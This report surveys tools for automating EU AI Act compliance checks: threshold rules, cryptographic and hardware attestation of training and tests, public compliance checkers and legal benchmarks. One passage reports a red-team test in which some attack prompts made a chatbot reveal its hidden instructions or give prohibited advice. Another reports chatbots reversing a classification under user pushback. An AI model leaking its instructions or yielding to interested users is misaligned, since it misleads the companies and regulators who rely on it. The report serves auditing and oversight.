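The main test was a chatbot for regulated advice that drew on 84,000 documents and answered 12,000 queries a day. Paul and Nandy treated it as high-risk because of its link to credit assessment. A team of lawyers and engineers had confirmed eight problems, and the software found all eight:

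- After three updates to the documents in six weeks, the rate of fabricated answers rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, and nobody reassessed the system.
- The logs did not record the randomness setting for each answer, so nobody could explain why identical questions got contradictory advice.
- Staff reviewed only 50 of the 12,000 daily answers.
- Nobody had tested the chatbot against attacks. In a test with 200 attack prompts, 23% revealed its hidden instructions and 8% produced prohibited advice.
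- A third of the 42,000 question-and-answer pairs used to adapt the model had no recorded source.
- Nobody had tested for bias, and three of the eight proxies varied with the user's apparent background.
- The risk register did not cover an ability that the model had gained through further training.
- Three changes to the prompts had triggered no compliance review.

The other system wrote 3,500 marketing items a day. The software and the manual audit again found the same four problems. The texts had no machine-readable mark showing that AI had written them, and product descriptions varied with the customer's implied background. The company had not recorded what its training texts covered, and the safety filter let through 34% of subtly misleading claims.

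The manual audit of the chatbot took 72 hours. With the software it took 18 hours, 75% less, and people spent 14 of those hours reviewing the failures it flagged. Paul and Nandy give no comparable figure for the marketing system. They also don't say how long it took to write and set up the 43 criteria, work that may be a large burden for a company with only one product.

Two systems are far too few to establish how accurate the software is. A checker that missed one problem in five would still have about a 7% chance of finding all 12. The comparison also leaves out false alarms on compliant systems, and the auditors may have missed problems too. Paul and Nandy do not say whether they wrote the criteria before seeing the audit's findings. Human reviewers will not notice a false pass if they check only flagged failures, as they did for the chatbot.

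Some of the legal conclusions are also doubtful. The marketing system was only limited-risk, so the requirements in Articles 10, 11 and 15 did not apply to it, and three of its four problems were poor practice rather than breaches of those articles. Paul and Nandy also describe the chatbot's lack of human oversight and continuous risk management as liable to penalties, but they were writing for the original deadline, which the EU has since postponed.

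Even declared numbers can be ambiguous. The software flagged a sample of 50 answers a day as "far short" of what was needed to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. That requirement could mean having a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, which takes 59 answers, so 50 is close. It could also mean estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points, in which case the company might need to review about 370.

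### From Article 15 to a pass-or-fail rule

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. For the ranking company, one sensible test is whether the layout of a CV affects the result. The company could take 1,000 past CVs, put the same text into a different layout and count how many applicants get the same shortlisting decision. With the Governance-as-Code formula and the numbers from the earlier example, the rule would be:

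```
threshold = max(0.90, 0.97 - 0.02)          # 0.95

PASS if  tested_version == current_version
    and  cvs_tested >= 1000
    and  same_decision / cvs_tested >= threshold
otherwise FAIL
```

Nearly everything in this rule is a choice that Article 15 leaves to the company:

| Choice | In this rule | What Article 15 provides |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of disturbance | CV layout | A reference to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" |
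| Measure | Same shortlisting decision | None |
| Sample | 1,000 past CVs | None |
| Baseline | 97%, from the company's own claim | A duty to declare accuracy, with no minimum |
| Tolerance | Two percentage points | A duty to perform "consistently" |
| Floor | 90% | The word "appropriate" |
| Groups | All applicants together | None |
| Statistical uncertainty | Ignored | None |
| Repetition | Every new version | "throughout their lifecycle" |

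These choices can change the outcome. If 955 of the 1,000 applicants get the same decision, the rate is 95.5% and the system passes. But with a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 94%, so the system would fail if the company required the lower end of the plausible range to clear the threshold. The average may also hide a lower rate in one group. If 100 of the applicants are over 50 and only 88 of them get the same decision, their rate is below even the floor.

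The rule also covers only a small part of Article 15. A model that rejected everybody would score 100%, so the company would need other rules for accuracy. It would also need rules for resistance to attack and, if the model keeps learning, feedback loops. The article's meaning is not fully settled either. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal difficulties and shortcomings in the article's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

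### China's numerical standard

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, supplies many of the numbers missing from Article 15. It covers generative AI services offered to the public, so it would not apply to the ranking software. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides an English translation in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

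| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| People check training data | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Software checks training data | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| People and software check the model's answers | 1,000 test questions each | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

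A service meets a requirement only if it achieves every expected result for it, apart from a few optional items. The provider's test bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, cover 31 types of risk and change at least once a month.

The standard's legal force is weaker than these figures suggest. The catalogue entry *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) lists it as a recommended standard, although it supports the official filing process for generative AI services. Its main text requires 90% of answers to be acceptable and bars providers from using a data source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", but most of the other figures are in an appendix marked "for reference". CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures in such a competitive industry. The authorities are also still developing their methods. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target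 large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that they had started work on a safety benchmark for AI models.

Applying a precise pass mark still requires judgement. Before anyone can calculate the 90%, a person or a classification model must decide whether each answer harms China's "national image" or promotes false information. The minimums for the 31 risks add up to 1,130 questions, so providers can draw the other 870 of the 2,000 from whichever risks their model handles best. Chance also affects the result, since a model that gives acceptable answers exactly 90% of the time would pass a test of 1,000 questions only about half the time.

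Like Article 15, the Chinese standard sets no minimum accuracy for models. It tells providers to use technical measures to reduce errors, and the assessor checks that these measures exist. The authorities did set numerical thresholds for content they wanted to keep out.

### Who should choose the numbers?

Vague wording in regulation is often deliberate. *CTRAG* (Roman, Rafferty and Devereux, 2026) cites research showing that simple rules cannot be used to assess many regulatory requirements, partly because the drafters wanted flexibility. With the word "appropriate", a requirement can be stricter for software that selects surgeons than for software that selects seasonal staff, and can become stricter for both as technology improves.

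Critics of encoding object that a fixed threshold removes this flexibility and gives the decision to the wrong person. An engineer who types 0.90 into a program has interpreted the law, perhaps without realising it. Sözen Esen (2026), in *The Translation Layer*, argues that audit frameworks define compliance as well as record it, and warns companies against completing checklists without understanding the risks behind them. Chaudhri and colleagues would keep the legal text authoritative and automate mainly the rules that need no human interpretation. If they are right, the 95.5% in the CV example is useful evidence for a lawyer but should not count as a finding of compliance by itself.

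Paul and Nandy reply that somebody has to set a threshold either way. A human auditor who accepts a rate of 95.5% has also applied one, but may never have written it down. A declared threshold has a stated source, so others can dispute it. The company can also change it after a court ruling or a new standard without rewriting the program. Declaring it saves legal work too, because a lawyer can review the threshold once and software can then apply it to hundreds of versions.

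This is a good answer to the claim that manual audits are more transparent, but only if someone outside the company sees the numbers. Most providers of Annex III systems assess themselves, so their thresholds may stay in internal files until an authority asks for them. Article 15 requires the ranking company to tell the employer how accurate the system is and how it measured this, but not what drop in robustness it tolerates. A rejected applicant whose CV had an unusual layout would probably see none of these figures.

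Disclosure also doesn't give the engineer any authority to interpret the law. Harmonised standards would partly solve that problem by having a recognised body make the choice. Lawyers are also trying to narrow the range of defensible answers without fixing a single number. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes legal tests for which safeguards count as appropriate and state of the art. Until such guidance is settled, a checker could refer close cases to a person instead of always returning a pass or a fail. The CV result would be a close case because its margin of error includes the threshold.

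## Collecting evidence about a system and proving it is true

A checker needs facts about seven things to judge whether the applicant-ranking software complies with Articles 9 to 15, and missing facts about any of them can produce a false pass.

| Subject | What the checker needs to know | How a missing or outdated fact causes a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The software ranks job applicants | An old description covers only sorting CVs by date, so the checker decides the system is not high-risk |
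| Data | Where the past applications came from and whom they cover | A supplier leaves out that they all came from one country |
| Models | Which model ranks applicants and which one reads their CVs | A supplier has replaced the CV reader since the last check |
| Code | What happens before and after the ranking | A separate filter rejects people with career breaks before the model sees them |
| Tests | Accuracy and bias results | The results belong to the previous version |
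| Logs | Which events the system records | An update switched off part of the logging |
| Human oversight | Whether recruiters can reverse a ranking | The button exists, but recruiters have no time to use it |

Marino and Lane want this information to cover everything that bears on compliance, to reflect the system's current state, and to be attestable if it comes from an untrusted source. They consider information risky if it is even a fraction of a second out of date. That may be true of logs during a cyberattack, but the origin of a training set does not change by the hour. For most facts, evidence that describes the version now in use is enough.

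A checker also needs to be able to report that evidence is missing. If it finds no bias test on file and treats that as compliance, it produces the kind of false pass shown in the table.

### Machine-readable evidence, step by step

Suppose the ranking company runs the CV-layout test described earlier. It could turn the result into evidence that software can read in five steps:

1. Someone writes down the measure, the pass mark and the legal requirement they support.
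2. Software calculates a hash of the model, the test data and the test code. A hash is a digital fingerprint, which changes whenever the file does.
3. The software runs the test and records the result, the time and the versions of the programs it used.
4. It compares the result with the pass mark.
5. It signs the record with the company's private key and stores it.

The record might look like this:

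```
requirement:  Article 15, robustness
model:        ranker version 14, hash 9f2c...
test data:    1,000 past CVs, hash 41ab...
measured:     0.955
pass mark:    0.95
run at:       2026-12-01 09:14
result:       pass
signed by:    ranking company
```

Before relying on a model's test record, a checker can hash the model now in use and compare that hash with the one in the record. If they differ, the company has changed the model since the test, and the result may no longer hold.

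Some of the systems that Nirujan and colleagues review combine the hashes of data, settings, code and model into a single hash. HyCoSS, for example, calculates each hash from those below it and places the top one on a shared ledger, so a change to any file is detectable. A hash doesn't show what a file is for, which process produced it or who approved it, so other systems store that information as well.

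### OSCAL for AI

Companies and auditors could exchange such records more easily in a common format, and cloud security already has one. The US standards agency NIST developed OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, for recording security requirements, test plans, results and repairs in structured files. FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for the US government, requires it. In April, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, proposed 16 additional properties to adapt OSCAL to AI.

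| Purpose | Properties |
|---|---|
| Define the test | Metric, comparison operator, threshold, severity, and target (system, dataset or model) |
| Control when and how it runs | Lifecycle phase, evaluation method, evaluation window, and enforcement mode |
| Link it to the company's decisions | Identifiers for the risk, its treatment, the policy and the objective |
| Justify the threshold | Reason for the number, criteria for accepting the remaining risk, and record of any consultation |

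The properties in the last row require a company to name the source of its numbers. One example cites the Four-Fifths Rule, a 1978 US employment guideline under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most favoured group's. An auditor can then object that this guideline has no authority over credit scoring in Europe.

The system has three layers. In the policy layer, a compliance officer writes the tests as policy code. In the evidence layer, a developer adds a short wrapper to the training script. The wrapper starts seven monitoring tools, which trace the code, hash the data and model, list the software components, and record the computing environment, hardware use and carbon emissions. They also verify that the tests ran. The enforcement layer picks each metric from a library of 104 functions, calculates it and compares it with the threshold. If a test fails, the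 software logs the failure, issues a warning or stops the training, depending on the setting. It also opens a repair item linked to the risk.

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried this on a simple credit-scoring model, using a public German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants.

| Test | Measured | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: size of the smaller outcome class relative to the larger | 0.429 | above 0.20 | Pass |
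| Data: ratio of outcome rates by gender | 0.818 | above 0.80 | Pass |
| Data: ratio of outcome rates by age | 0.286 | above 0.50 | Fail |
| Model: accuracy | 0.795 | 0.70 | Pass |
| Model: difference in outcome rates by gender | 0.012 | below 0.10 | Pass |

The developers had adjusted the training only for gender, so the age disparity remained. The software detected it and opened a repair item.

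The gender result is less clear. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues also give the underlying rates, 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, and their ratio of 0.787 would fail. Both rates are close to 30%, the share of bad credit risks in this dataset, so the "positive" outcome appears to be a bad rating. Measured by good ratings, the ratio would be about 0.90 and would pass comfortably. A valid file can therefore contain a precise number without showing that it measures the right thing. The accuracy threshold is also weak, since a model that rated every applicant a good risk would be right 70% of the time.

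The other trial used a published model that marks 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. The software produced 37 results, broken down by patients' age and gender, for measures such as how closely the marked areas overlap the true ones. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues do not report the scores, so the trial shows only that the same software works with a very different model. They also place the system in Annex III, although AI in medical devices normally counts as high-risk through the product laws listed in Annex I.

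Both trials counted as successful if the software produced usable evidence files. The results files matched NIST's official schema, but no outside auditor used them to assess a system. Cilla Ugarte also founded the company that develops the software, but the code is open source, so others can repeat the trials.

### Compliance Cards

The OSCAL software records what happens on a company's own computers. It can hash a language model that the company downloaded, but it cannot determine how the model's developers trained it. Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues had earlier addressed this in *Compliance Cards* (2024) by asking each supplier to describe its own contribution. Supply chains can have several layers. Apple, for example, trained its OpenELM language model on four datasets, one of which combines 22 others.

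The system uses three kinds of card:

- The provider completes a project card, which covers the intended purpose, whether the product is on the EU market, any exceptions or banned practices, and the measures taken under Articles 9 to 15.
- Each dataset supplier completes a data card, which covers the data's intended purpose, governance, documentation and quality management.
- Each model supplier completes a model card, which covers risk management, training data, documentation, transparency, oversight and accuracy.

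Every card lists attributes whose values come from a fixed set, such as yes or no. All suppliers use the same attributes, so nobody has to translate one supplier's report into another's terms.

The algorithm is a series of if-then rules written in Python. The project card largely determines which requirements apply, and the algorithm then checks all the cards for the relevant facts. A simplified rule might predict non-compliance if the system is high-risk and the data card for any training set shows no examination for bias. The ranking company could swap one dataset's card for another's and immediately see how the prediction changed, before buying either dataset.

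A supplier cannot establish every fact alone, however. Whether data are representative depends on who will use the finished product. A data broker that sells applications for warehouse jobs cannot know whether they resemble applications for nursing jobs. The intended purpose appears on every kind of card, which helps expose a mismatch, but someone still has to compare the two groups of applicants.

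Marino and colleagues left it to future work to test the system's accuracy, speed and cost, and to find ways to verify what suppliers enter. A supplier that wants a sale has a reason to answer "yes", and the system would use a false "yes" in its prediction without checking it.

### Signed records

The form of attestation that requires the least computation is a digital signature, which an ordinary computer can produce in a fraction of a second. The signer creates it from a file's hash and a private key, and it proves that the holder of that key approved the file and that nobody has altered the file since. The signature does not show that the file's contents are true, but it gives the buyer a specific statement to hold the supplier to.

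*Attestream* (Oda, 2026) applies this to data that a seller delivers continuously for machine learning. Seller and buyer both sign each delivery. Later entries on a blockchain, a shared ledger designed to resist alteration, record when the buyer trains a model on the data and when the buyer distributes that model. The seller makes further deliveries conditional on these usage reports. A buyer could still train another model on the data without reporting it.

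Random checks make it harder to leave things out. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a signed chain of records that covers every training step, including hashes of the data and compressed summaries of the model before and after. Software then repeats randomly chosen steps and checks the results against the records. If it repeats 1% of steps and a trainer has falsified 100, there is about a 37% chance that none of the falsified steps is repeated. With 500 falsified steps, the chance falls below 1%.

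An auditor can use the chain to check whether training included a particular record. Proving that a trainer used certain data and left out other data requires access to both the model and the training data. An auditor with access only to the finished model can run fewer checks. Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In their 2-billion-parameter reference run, the method made training at most 1.19 times slower and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. This low overhead depends on the assumption that the trainer cannot copy or alter a deliberately obscured program that signs the records on the trainer's own machine.

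### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that hardware isolates from the machine's owner. The chip signs a statement of which program it is running, so an outsider can check the program before sending it confidential data. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to test a model when its provider will not reveal the model and the auditor will not reveal the test:

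1. The auditor and regulator agree on the test code and data.
2. The secure machine starts from published software, creates an encryption key and signs a statement about both.
3. The provider and the auditor verify that statement, then encrypt the model and the test so that only the secure machine can read them.
4. The machine runs the test and signs a record that links the result to the hashes of the model, test code and test data.
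5. The machine publishes the record. When it later runs the same model for customers, it can attach proof to each answer that the answer came from the tested model.

The prototype ran a language model with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's secure hardware, without a graphics processor. Processing 100,000 tokens, or pieces of text, cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues give a headline figure of 21.7 times, but their results show that this figure compares a graphics processor with an ordinary processor outside the secure environment. The prototype processed 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the graphics processor.

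The model's parameters were stored at lower precision to fit into memory, and it scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision version. The hardware can attest that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but a good result for the copy does not prove that the original would get the same result.

Newer hardware has made the method much more practical. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, combined a secure Intel processor with an Nvidia H100 graphics processor with its own security features. Their system attests statistics about a dataset, as well as training, fine-tuning, testing and individual conversations. It keeps large datasets on an ordinary disk and reads records in random order, so it uses a hash that does not depend on the order. Common operations took less than 11% longer. The stated aim was low overhead compared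 with other work in the same secure environment, so this figure may not reflect the full slowdown from moving off ordinary hardware.

Companies with older graphics processors have fewer options. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), training a large model entirely inside a secure conventional processor is often impractical. The paper's design sends the heavy calculations to an untrusted graphics processor and repeats a random sample of them inside the secure processor.

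All these methods require trust in the hardware's manufacturer. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from the threats they consider and rely on other defences to prevent leaks through side channels, such as the timing of calculations. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several manufacturers' hardware. That makes a false result harder to produce, but a flaw in any one machine could then expose the confidential model. Even flawless hardware does not ensure that the test is well designed.

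### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The company first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. It can then prove that this model produced a certain result from certain inputs.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how this works for neural networks. Software rewrites the calculation as equations over whole numbers, keeping only the remainders after division by a large prime. Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, in which each entry of the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck checks such a sum in short rounds, each of which halves the number of terms left, so a sum of about a billion terms needs only 30 rounds. In every round the verifier asks an unpredictable question, and a company with a false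 total will almost certainly fail at some point. For functions that are hard to write as equations, the proof shows that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed beforehand.

Checking a proof is usually fast, but producing one is slow because it must account for every intermediate value.

| What the company proves | Model size (parameters) | Time to prove | Time to check | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
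| A language model's processing of one 2,048-token text | 13 billion | Almost 15 minutes | Near zero | Xia and colleagues |
| One step of fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model | 3–13 billion | 2–4 minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step | 14–31% of proving time in separate measurements | Xia and colleagues |

Proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps at the reported speeds would therefore take roughly 34 to 69 hours. A proof can also fail for lack of memory. Xia and colleagues found that proving one step for a model with 13 billion parameters required too much memory for a 40-gigabyte graphics processor, but took 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte one.

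Proving how the finished model performs takes much less computation. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the company commits to its model before the auditor chooses the test texts, so it cannot adapt the model to them. The company then proves the model's score on those texts. The auditor can choose what the score measures, for example the difference in average error between two groups.

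Liang and colleagues report that producing a proof for a 512-token text took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. The smaller models also need a one-off commitment, which takes about two to three and a half minutes. An earlier method needed 882 seconds for a single training step of an image model with about 10 million parameters.

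These times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations, made with artificial inputs, so a complete audit may take longer. The CV-layout test compares 1,000 CVs in two layouts. If each CV fits into 512 tokens and the company proves each result separately, the proofs would take 23 to 33 hours for a model of the smaller size. That might be acceptable for a yearly audit, but probably not for updates every two weeks.

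Liang and colleagues warn that such a proof does not guarantee a model's safety, provenance or fitness for a particular use. Proofs of training have a similar limit. *ZKBoost* (2026), which covers a popular method based on decision trees, defines a proof of training as showing that the company knows a dataset from which the stated training method produces the model. This definition does not require the dataset to be of good quality.

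### A dataset from a stranger

Suppose the ranking company buys 200,000 past job applications, along with the hiring decisions, from a broker it has never dealt with. Under Article 10, the company must show that the data are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and that it has examined them for bias.

Once it has the file, the company can count duplicates and compare age groups without cryptography. Attestation is useful before the sale, when the broker does not want to reveal the data, and later, when the company must convince an auditor without handing over applicants' personal details. Before the sale, secure hardware could run the company's tests and sign a report that 2% of entries are missing and 6% of applicants are over 50. After delivery, the company would compare hashes to check that it had received the tested file.

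For the later audit, the company could use ZkAudit, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes. A provider commits to its dataset and model and proves that training on that dataset produced the model. Auditors can then request further calculations on both without seeing either.

All this evidence could look just as good if the broker had invented the applicants. Generated CVs can be complete, free of duplicates and perfectly balanced. Research on proofs of training generally doesn't address this problem. Like earlier work, *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that the dataset is authentic and excludes attacks that use a forged one. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data, and points to missing licence and attribution details in widely used datasets.

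Someone closer to the source therefore has to vouch for the records. In *ZKPROV* (2025), an authority such as a healthcare institution authenticates datasets, and a proof links a model's answers to one of those datasets. Similarly, employers that collected job applications could sign the files they export.

If the employers have not done so, the company can check a sample. The broker commits to the whole file, the company picks 300 records at random, and the original employers confirm or correct them. If all 300 are right, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records are wrong, provided the employers answer accurately. The broker must commit first, or it could fix the chosen records before handing them over.

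Each kind of evidence supports a different claim:

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What someone must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| The broker delivered this file | Signature and matching hash | Whether its contents are true |
| A test found 2% of entries missing | Signed result from secure hardware, or a zero-knowledge proof | Whether 2% is acceptable and the test was suitable |
| The applications are real | Employers' signatures or a random sample | Whether the employers kept accurate records |
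| The company trained its model on this file | Training witness or proof of training | Whether it should have used the file |
| The data represent future applicants | Comparison with people who apply to the software's customers | How close a match is "sufficiently representative" |
| The hiring decisions are good examples to learn from | Review of how the employers made them | Whether past discrimination affected them |

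The first four claims concern what the file is and what people did with it. Whether the data is fit for use depends mainly on the last two, and the company needs information from outside the file to support them. If the applications came from warehouses and the company sells its software to hospitals, the data could be unsuitable even if every signature and proof were valid. The company would have to find applications for hospital jobs or limit the product's intended purpose to warehouse recruitment.

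## Judging compliance from questionnaires and documents

A company that can prove its test results are authentic may still not know whether they satisfy the law. Public compliance checkers use the user's answers to a questionnaire to determine a legal category, usually with a list of duties. Language models can also read the technical documentation itself. Both methods depend on the provider's own description of its system, and researchers have tested both mostly on invented systems.

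### Public compliance checkers

In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) collected 45 of these tools and selected 12 that were open to the public, performed an actual assessment, had a significant number of users and followed the final text of the Act. The European Commission runs one of the 12. Another, from a non-profit organisation, had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, so an error in it could mislead many companies.

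| Type of tool | Number | What the user provides | How the tool reaches a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching questionnaire | 6 | Answers about the system's purpose, sector and so on | Each answer determines the next question |
| Fixed questionnaire | 2 | Answers to one list of questions | Every user gets the same questions |
| Chatbot | 2 | A description or replies in ordinary language | One is a customised ChatGPT, and the other mostly follows a script |
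| Technical analysis tool | 2 | A model's outputs or documentation | COMPL-AI scores language models on benchmarks, and AI Compliance Verifier compares documentation with a checklist |

Tao and colleagues wrote six scenarios to cover the Act's main outcomes: emotion recognition at work (banned), CV screening (high-risk), a shop's chatbot (transparency duties), a general-purpose model (separate duties), a spam filter (minimal risk) and a model used only for research (outside the Act). They entered each scenario into the eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports. They left out the other four tools, whose outputs were too different to compare.

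One tool's reports averaged 46 words and another's averaged 1,023. All eight tools gave a risk level and listed some duties, but only four determined whether the user was a provider or a deployer. Without that information, a tool might tell an employer that uses the applicant-ranking software to write technical documentation, which is the software company's job.

### Hedging and missing instructions

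To measure how definite the reports were, Tao and colleagues counted the sentences that contained at least one of 213 expressions of doubt or condition, such as "may". On average, 65% of a report's sentences did. Averages for individual tools ranged from 34% to 92%, though the tool with the highest rate wrote only about three sentences per report, so a single "may" made a large difference. Among applications, CV screening had the lowest rate, at 49%, perhaps because the Act names recruitment as a high-risk use.

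The other measure, keyword loss of specificity, concerns sentences with words such as "must", "should" or "need". It is the share of these sentences that do not tell the reader what to do. The average was 0.84, after excluding eight reports with no such words. For example, one report told the user to follow the transparency obligations in Article 50, which did not count as an instruction because it named a duty without explaining how to fulfil it. Another report's advice to change the system's area of application did count.

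The average score falls from 0.84 to 0.33 if statements of legal duties also count as instructions. Some of the tools are offered only for classifying a system, so a list of duties may be all that users should expect from them.

Neither measure shows whether a report is correct. A report that confidently put the ranking software in the wrong category would have a perfect score for hedging. Some hedging is appropriate, because the answer may depend on a fact the tool lacks. Tao and colleagues recommend that a report give its current conclusion, name the missing fact and explain how that fact would change the result.

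TÜV Risk Navigator gave the least hedged results of the tools, and it also contained a clear legal error. If a user selected "real-time biometric identification", it immediately classified the system as prohibited, but the Act's ban covers only remote identification in public places for law enforcement. A company with a lawful private system had to give a false answer to continue.

### How often is the category right?

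Tao and colleagues did not establish the correct legal answer for every report, so their study gives no overall error rate. But they found that none of the 12 tools visibly checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent, which is an obvious source of errors. One questionnaire used a double negative in a yes-or-no question. A user who misunderstands a legal term can get the wrong category even if the tool's rules are correct.

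The *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* provides error rates for a small language model that looked up relevant articles of the Act before classifying a system. The test had 339 short scenarios. The table gives the model's recall and precision for each category, and F1, which combines the two into a score with a maximum of 1.

| Category | Scenarios | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
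| High-risk | 86 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Limited risk | 84 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Minimal risk | 99 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.45 |

The model recognised fewer than a third of the minimal-risk systems and put far too many systems in the limited-risk category. Such mistakes cause unnecessary work. Its errors on high-risk systems are more serious. Recall for that category was 0.88, so the model misclassified about 10 of the 86 high-risk systems. If it put any of them in a lower category, their providers would overlook all the duties in Articles 9 to 15.

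These results are only as reliable as the labels, which no legal expert has validated. Another language model wrote each scenario for a specified risk level, and that level became the label. Some scenarios were ambiguous, such as one about a system that manipulates social media content to influence voters, which might be high-risk or banned. The benchmark also defines limited risk partly by Article 10, although that article applies only to high-risk systems. The low scores for the two lower categories may therefore reflect wrong labels as well as classification errors.

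### Few tools reach Articles 9 to 15

Ten of the 12 public tools cover prohibited practices, and ten cover high-risk classification. Only four or five cover each of Articles 9 to 15, and none of the six branching questionnaires covers any of them. Even these counts are generous, because they include the two chatbots for all seven articles, though the chatbots may only discuss an article if the user asks.

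The gap is understandable. A few questions can establish that a product ranks job applicants, but checking whether its training data are representative or its logs are complete takes evidence that the questionnaires do not collect. Most of these tools therefore do not cover the expensive part of compliance for the ranking company.

### When the user objects

A chatbot's finding may change when a user objects or when its underlying model changes. In one conversation that Tao and colleagues recorded, a chatbot wrongly classified a high-risk system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. The new answer was correct, but a company with a banned product could object in the same way. Tao and colleagues also gave the chatbot EU AI Act Insight the same prompt with two underlying models. It wrongly returned "prohibited" with GPT-4o and correctly returned "high-risk"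 with GPT-5. An update to the underlying model could therefore reverse a finding even if neither the law nor the product had changed.

One conversation cannot show how common this behaviour is. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, tested eight assistants on 110 questions about the Act. A language model marked each answer against up to five criteria written by experts. In the harder version, the question came after a nine-turn conversation. Once the assistant had answered, a simulated user warned that the answer might contain hallucinations (invented content) and invited it to reconsider, and only the revised answer counted.

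| Assistant | Fully correct, standard test | Fully correct, harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 90.3% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.5 with excerpts from the Act | 89.4% | 89.1% |
| Pharos Labs | 89.1% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89.1% | 84.8% |
| Antifragile AI | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Anonymous company | 80.6% | 85.2% |
| Unnamed model with built-in search | 70.9% | 76.7% |
| Anonymous university laboratory | 62.7% | 61.8% |

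The four best assistants lost between 0.3 and 4.3 percentage points. Two weaker ones improved by about five, apparently because the warning prompted them to correct poor first answers. These results suggest that vague criticism does little harm, but they are weak evidence of how assistants would respond to a user with a stake in the outcome. The simulated user never argued for a particular answer, whereas a provider might insist repeatedly that its product is not high-risk.

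Specialised products also showed little advantage in the test. Only two of the five purpose-built assistants, Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI, beat all three general-purpose systems overall. The overall score counted short answers, precise references and speed as well as correctness. On correctness alone, those two were about level with GPT-5.5 when it had excerpts from the Act.

The most failures came on the question of whether a system is high-risk if it only structures or deduplicates information for a use listed in Annex III. The experts wanted a clear "no", and "not necessarily" counted as wrong. But such a system is high-risk if it profiles people, so "not necessarily" is arguably the better answer. Virgolin and colleagues accept that this criterion may partly reflect the annotator's preference. Training an assistant to score well on such questions could make it overconfident.

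### AIReg-Bench: reading technical documentation

Knowing the law is only part of an assessment. AIReg-Bench, which Marino and colleagues built, tests whether language models that read technical documentation judge compliance as legal experts do. Hardly any real documentation under the Act is public, so they used GPT-4.1 mini to generate 120 fictional excerpts in three steps:

1. The model described a high-risk system for one of eight uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring or exam monitoring.
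2. Given that description and the text of Article 9, 10, 12, 14 or 15, it devised subtle ways in which the system could breach the article.
3. It wrote the matching section of the technical documentation, without stating whether the system complied.

Marino and colleagues steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach. They then asked two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student to score the excerpts. Three of the six read each excerpt and independently rated the probability that the system complied, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They also rated how plausible the excerpt was as real documentation, and the median rating was 4 out of 5.

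One excerpt described a traffic-hazard warning system trained mainly on data from wealthy central districts. Outlying areas had about 35% of the road network but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports. The system's risk scores for incidents there were 17% lower on average. The fictional provider had only partly corrected the bias and had warned users. The three experts gave the system 2, 3 and 3 for compliance with Article 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 3, for much the same reasons.

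The experts often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among several raters, is 1 when they agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. The experts' alpha was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues consider moderate but too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from one unusually strict annotator and one unusually lenient one. Without them, alpha rises to 0.786.

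Marino and colleagues judged the models against the median of the three experts' scores. The median reduces the influence of one eccentric reader, but it can also hide a serious doubt. In the most extreme case, the experts gave a credit-scoring system 1, 5 and 5 for risk management. The median is 5, although one of the three thought the system very unlikely to comply.

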